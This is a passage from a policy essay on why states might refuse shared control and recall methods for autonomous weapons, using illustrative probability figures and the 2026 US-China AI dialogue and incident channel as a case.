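Despite that record, governments may stop working together. China and the United States opened a joint nuclear security centre outside Beijing about ten years ago. NTI (2026), an American non-profit that works on nuclear risks, reports that strategic competition has since derailed official engagement on nuclear security, although experts from the two countries met at the centre again in July 2026. The comparison with autonomous weapons is loose, however, because a government has little to gain from seeming careless about nuclear material that thieves could use against it.

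### Telling the reasons apart

An outside observer can't tell from the refusal alone why the navy refused shared control methods. The observer would have to look at how the navy treats its own weapons and which revised offer it would accept.

| Reason for refusing | What the state does about its own weapons | Offer that might satisfy it |
|---|---|---|
| Wants leverage from the danger | Advertises loose control | Only a method it can use in secret |
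| Fears hidden access | Builds its own controls | An open design that it can build itself |
| Fears exposing weaknesses | Builds its own controls and guards the details | An inspection limited to the result |
| Fears for its leaders | Spreads launch authority | A lock that deputies can open |
| Doesn't care or can't afford it | Does little and says little | Money or free equipment |

A navy that refuses shared control methods because it fears a backdoor has every reason to announce that its own recall link works, while a navy that wants leverage may build the same link and hide it. Observers therefore learn more from what a navy says about its controls than from whether it has any. This evidence is still imperfect, since a spokesman who admits to a fault may simply be telling the truth.

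Shared control methods can be revised to ease a navy's fears of a hidden backdoor or of exposing its electronics. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing verification tools in the open and paying people who find flaws, which makes a backdoor less likely. They also point to the Open Skies Treaty, which let countries fly unarmed observation aircraft over each other's territory. The observed country could inspect the aircraft first, and the sensors had an agreed resolution. At the reef, the equivalent might be an observer who watches from a mile away while the owner orders one of its own craft to stop. If the navy rejected even this, these fears would be a less convincing explanation for its refusal.

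The two explanations, leverage and ordinary secrecy, also predict different preferences among forms of cooperation. Bucknall and colleagues favour verification research and shared protocols mainly because these give less away than shared infrastructure or joint evaluations. A navy that wants leverage should prefer help it can use in secret, such as test equipment, and resist public protocols and inspections. Leverage is therefore a more plausible motive if a navy accepts foreign test equipment but rejects every public standard, while secrecy is more likely if it signs the standard but keeps foreigners away from its test range. This inference needs care because Bucknall and colleagues assess AI safety research in general, and two navies could study verification together without letting each other inspect their missiles.

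A navy's refusal of the recall link is, by itself, weak evidence that it wants leverage from loose control. Suppose, using invented figures, that 5 per cent of navies want such leverage and 80 per cent of those would refuse the link. If half of all other navies would also refuse it for their own reasons, a navy that refuses has about an 8 per cent chance of wanting leverage, up from 5 per cent. Now suppose 90 per cent of the refusing navies that want leverage also advertise poor control, while 5 per cent of the other refusing navies do. A navy that both refuses and advertises is then about 60 per cent likely to want leverage. In this example, an observer should pay more attention to whether a navy advertises poor control than to whether it refuses the link.

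### The American and Chinese dialogue

The United States and China have begun to discuss some of these methods. Their governments held a first dedicated dialogue on AI in Geneva in May 2024. In September 2026, after Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met at the White House, the two countries agreed to set up a new dialogue and a channel for AI incidents (Stan 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's preferred term for advanced AI. The White House said the new dialogue would meet by November (Berkowitz 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*).

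US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent described the agenda on 10 November, as reported in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He expected the two countries to share best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command of the technology. They had also agreed to set up a direct channel to alert each other to serious incidents. One purpose, he said, was to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems".

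An incident channel could weaken a threat like the one at the reef without changing any weapon. If a craft fires without orders, the owner can call the rival within minutes, explain what happened and offer to withdraw the other craft. If the call halves the chance that an attack leads to war, risks of 10 and 2 per cent become 5 and 1 per cent, and the rival compares 4 with 9.5. In the losing state's case, the channel would cut the risk from 40 per cent to 20, well below the 37.5 per cent that state needs. A government that relied on shared danger would therefore have as much reason to avoid the channel as to refuse a recall link.

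The owner could instead try to make its threat through the channel. A private message that the navy has lost contact with one of its craft might be more convincing than a remark to reporters, because a government caught lying on an emergency line would damage a channel it may need later. But if the rival suspected that the owner was using the line to frighten it, it would also doubt the owner's explanation after a real accident, when the owner would most need to be believed.

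The willingness of both governments to create a channel is only slight evidence against the idea that either wants to benefit from loose control, because agreeing to a channel requires little of them until there is an incident to report. The exchange of testing practices is also a limited form of sharing, and either government could use what it learns without showing the other any results. Bessent spoke about advanced models before their release, and a channel for serious AI incidents might or might not cover a patrol craft that fires on a ship.

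Trump and Xi reached the Shenzhen agreement on human involvement in military decisions nine days after Bessent's remarks. If both governments put it into practice, it could restrict weapons like the patrol craft more directly than the September agreement does. It may not make them much safer, however. In his CNAS report, Danzig considers the benefit of keeping humans in the loop to be small and declining.

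The American side has also shown some reluctance. When Trump agreed to the alert system in September, he said he did not want to add new guardrails, because he wanted to preserve American leadership in AI. This objection is about competition, and a government could raise it even if its weapons were perfectly reliable. Neither government has yet given observers a clearer test of its motives. If one of them accepted the incident channel for commercial models but insisted on excluding autonomous weapons, and its officials also began to hint that those weapons might not obey orders, the desire for leverage would become a much more plausible explanation.
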